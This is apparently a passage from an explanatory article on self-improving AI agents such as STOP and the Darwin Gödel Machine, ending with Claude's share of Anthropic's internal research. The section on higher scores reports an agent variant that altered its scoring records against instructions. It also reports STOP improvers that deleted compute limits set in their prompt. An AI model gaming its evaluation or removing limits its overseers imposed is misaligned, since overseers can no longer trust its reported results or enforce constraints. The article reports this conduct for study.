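| | SEAL | STOP | Darwin Gödel Machine | DGM-Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Weights change; structure and fine-tuning procedure fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Prompts | Fixed | Editable, except the description of the score | The agent's own are editable; the prompt that requests improvements is fixed | Editable |
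| Tools | Fixed | The model and the scoring function, within set budgets | Editable, starting from two | Editable, starting from two |
| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Acceptance rule | Best or successful edits during training; none afterwards | The current improver chooses its successor | Any child that can still edit code | Archive and choice of parents fixed in the main experiments |

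STOP gives the learner the most control over which candidates to accept, because the code that compares them is part of the improver, and each improver can rewrite that code. The scoring function is not part of the improver.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the fixed prompt for o1 contained a good deal of help, including a description of how the agent's code was organised, advice to make tools general and a warning against endless loops. It also included the benchmark's private tests, which the agent could not see while solving the tasks. Copying the answers into the agent would have been an easy way to raise the score. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this when they inspected the changes, and the gains on a different benchmark make it unlikely that copying explains the whole improvement.

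The fixed base model matters most because it supplies the programming knowledge behind every change, as STOP's failures with weaker models show. Compared with the learners of the 1990s, these agents start with most of the problem solved. They also rely on repeatable tests, and none has been shown to work from the experience of a single life instead.

### Higher scores without better work

A program that can rewrite itself to raise its score may do so without improving its work. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop a language model from reporting tool use that had not happened. One variant reached the maximum score after two changes, but it had altered the records used for scoring, despite an instruction to leave them alone, and the fault remained. Another variant scored lower but reduced the false reports.

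This happened less often when the agents could not see the code that checked for the fault, but it still happened. STOP had a related problem. Zelikman and colleagues first wrote the limits on computing time into the improver's prompt, but later versions of the improver removed them, and the researchers then moved the limits into the scoring function.

Such a variant is more troublesome in an archive, because its high score also makes it a likely parent of new variants. A stricter statistical test would not detect it, since its higher score is real and repeatable. To detect it, someone has to look at what the agent does or measure the result in a way the agent can't influence.

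### Language models in laboratories' own research

AI companies also use language models to help develop new models. This differs from an agent rewriting its own program, because the model that helps does not thereby change how it learns. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The estimate is based on about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records and rated by Claude models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). It measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the research goes. If the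 remaining tasks or the supply of computing power limit the pace, a laboratory could hand over a quarter of its work and speed up only a little.
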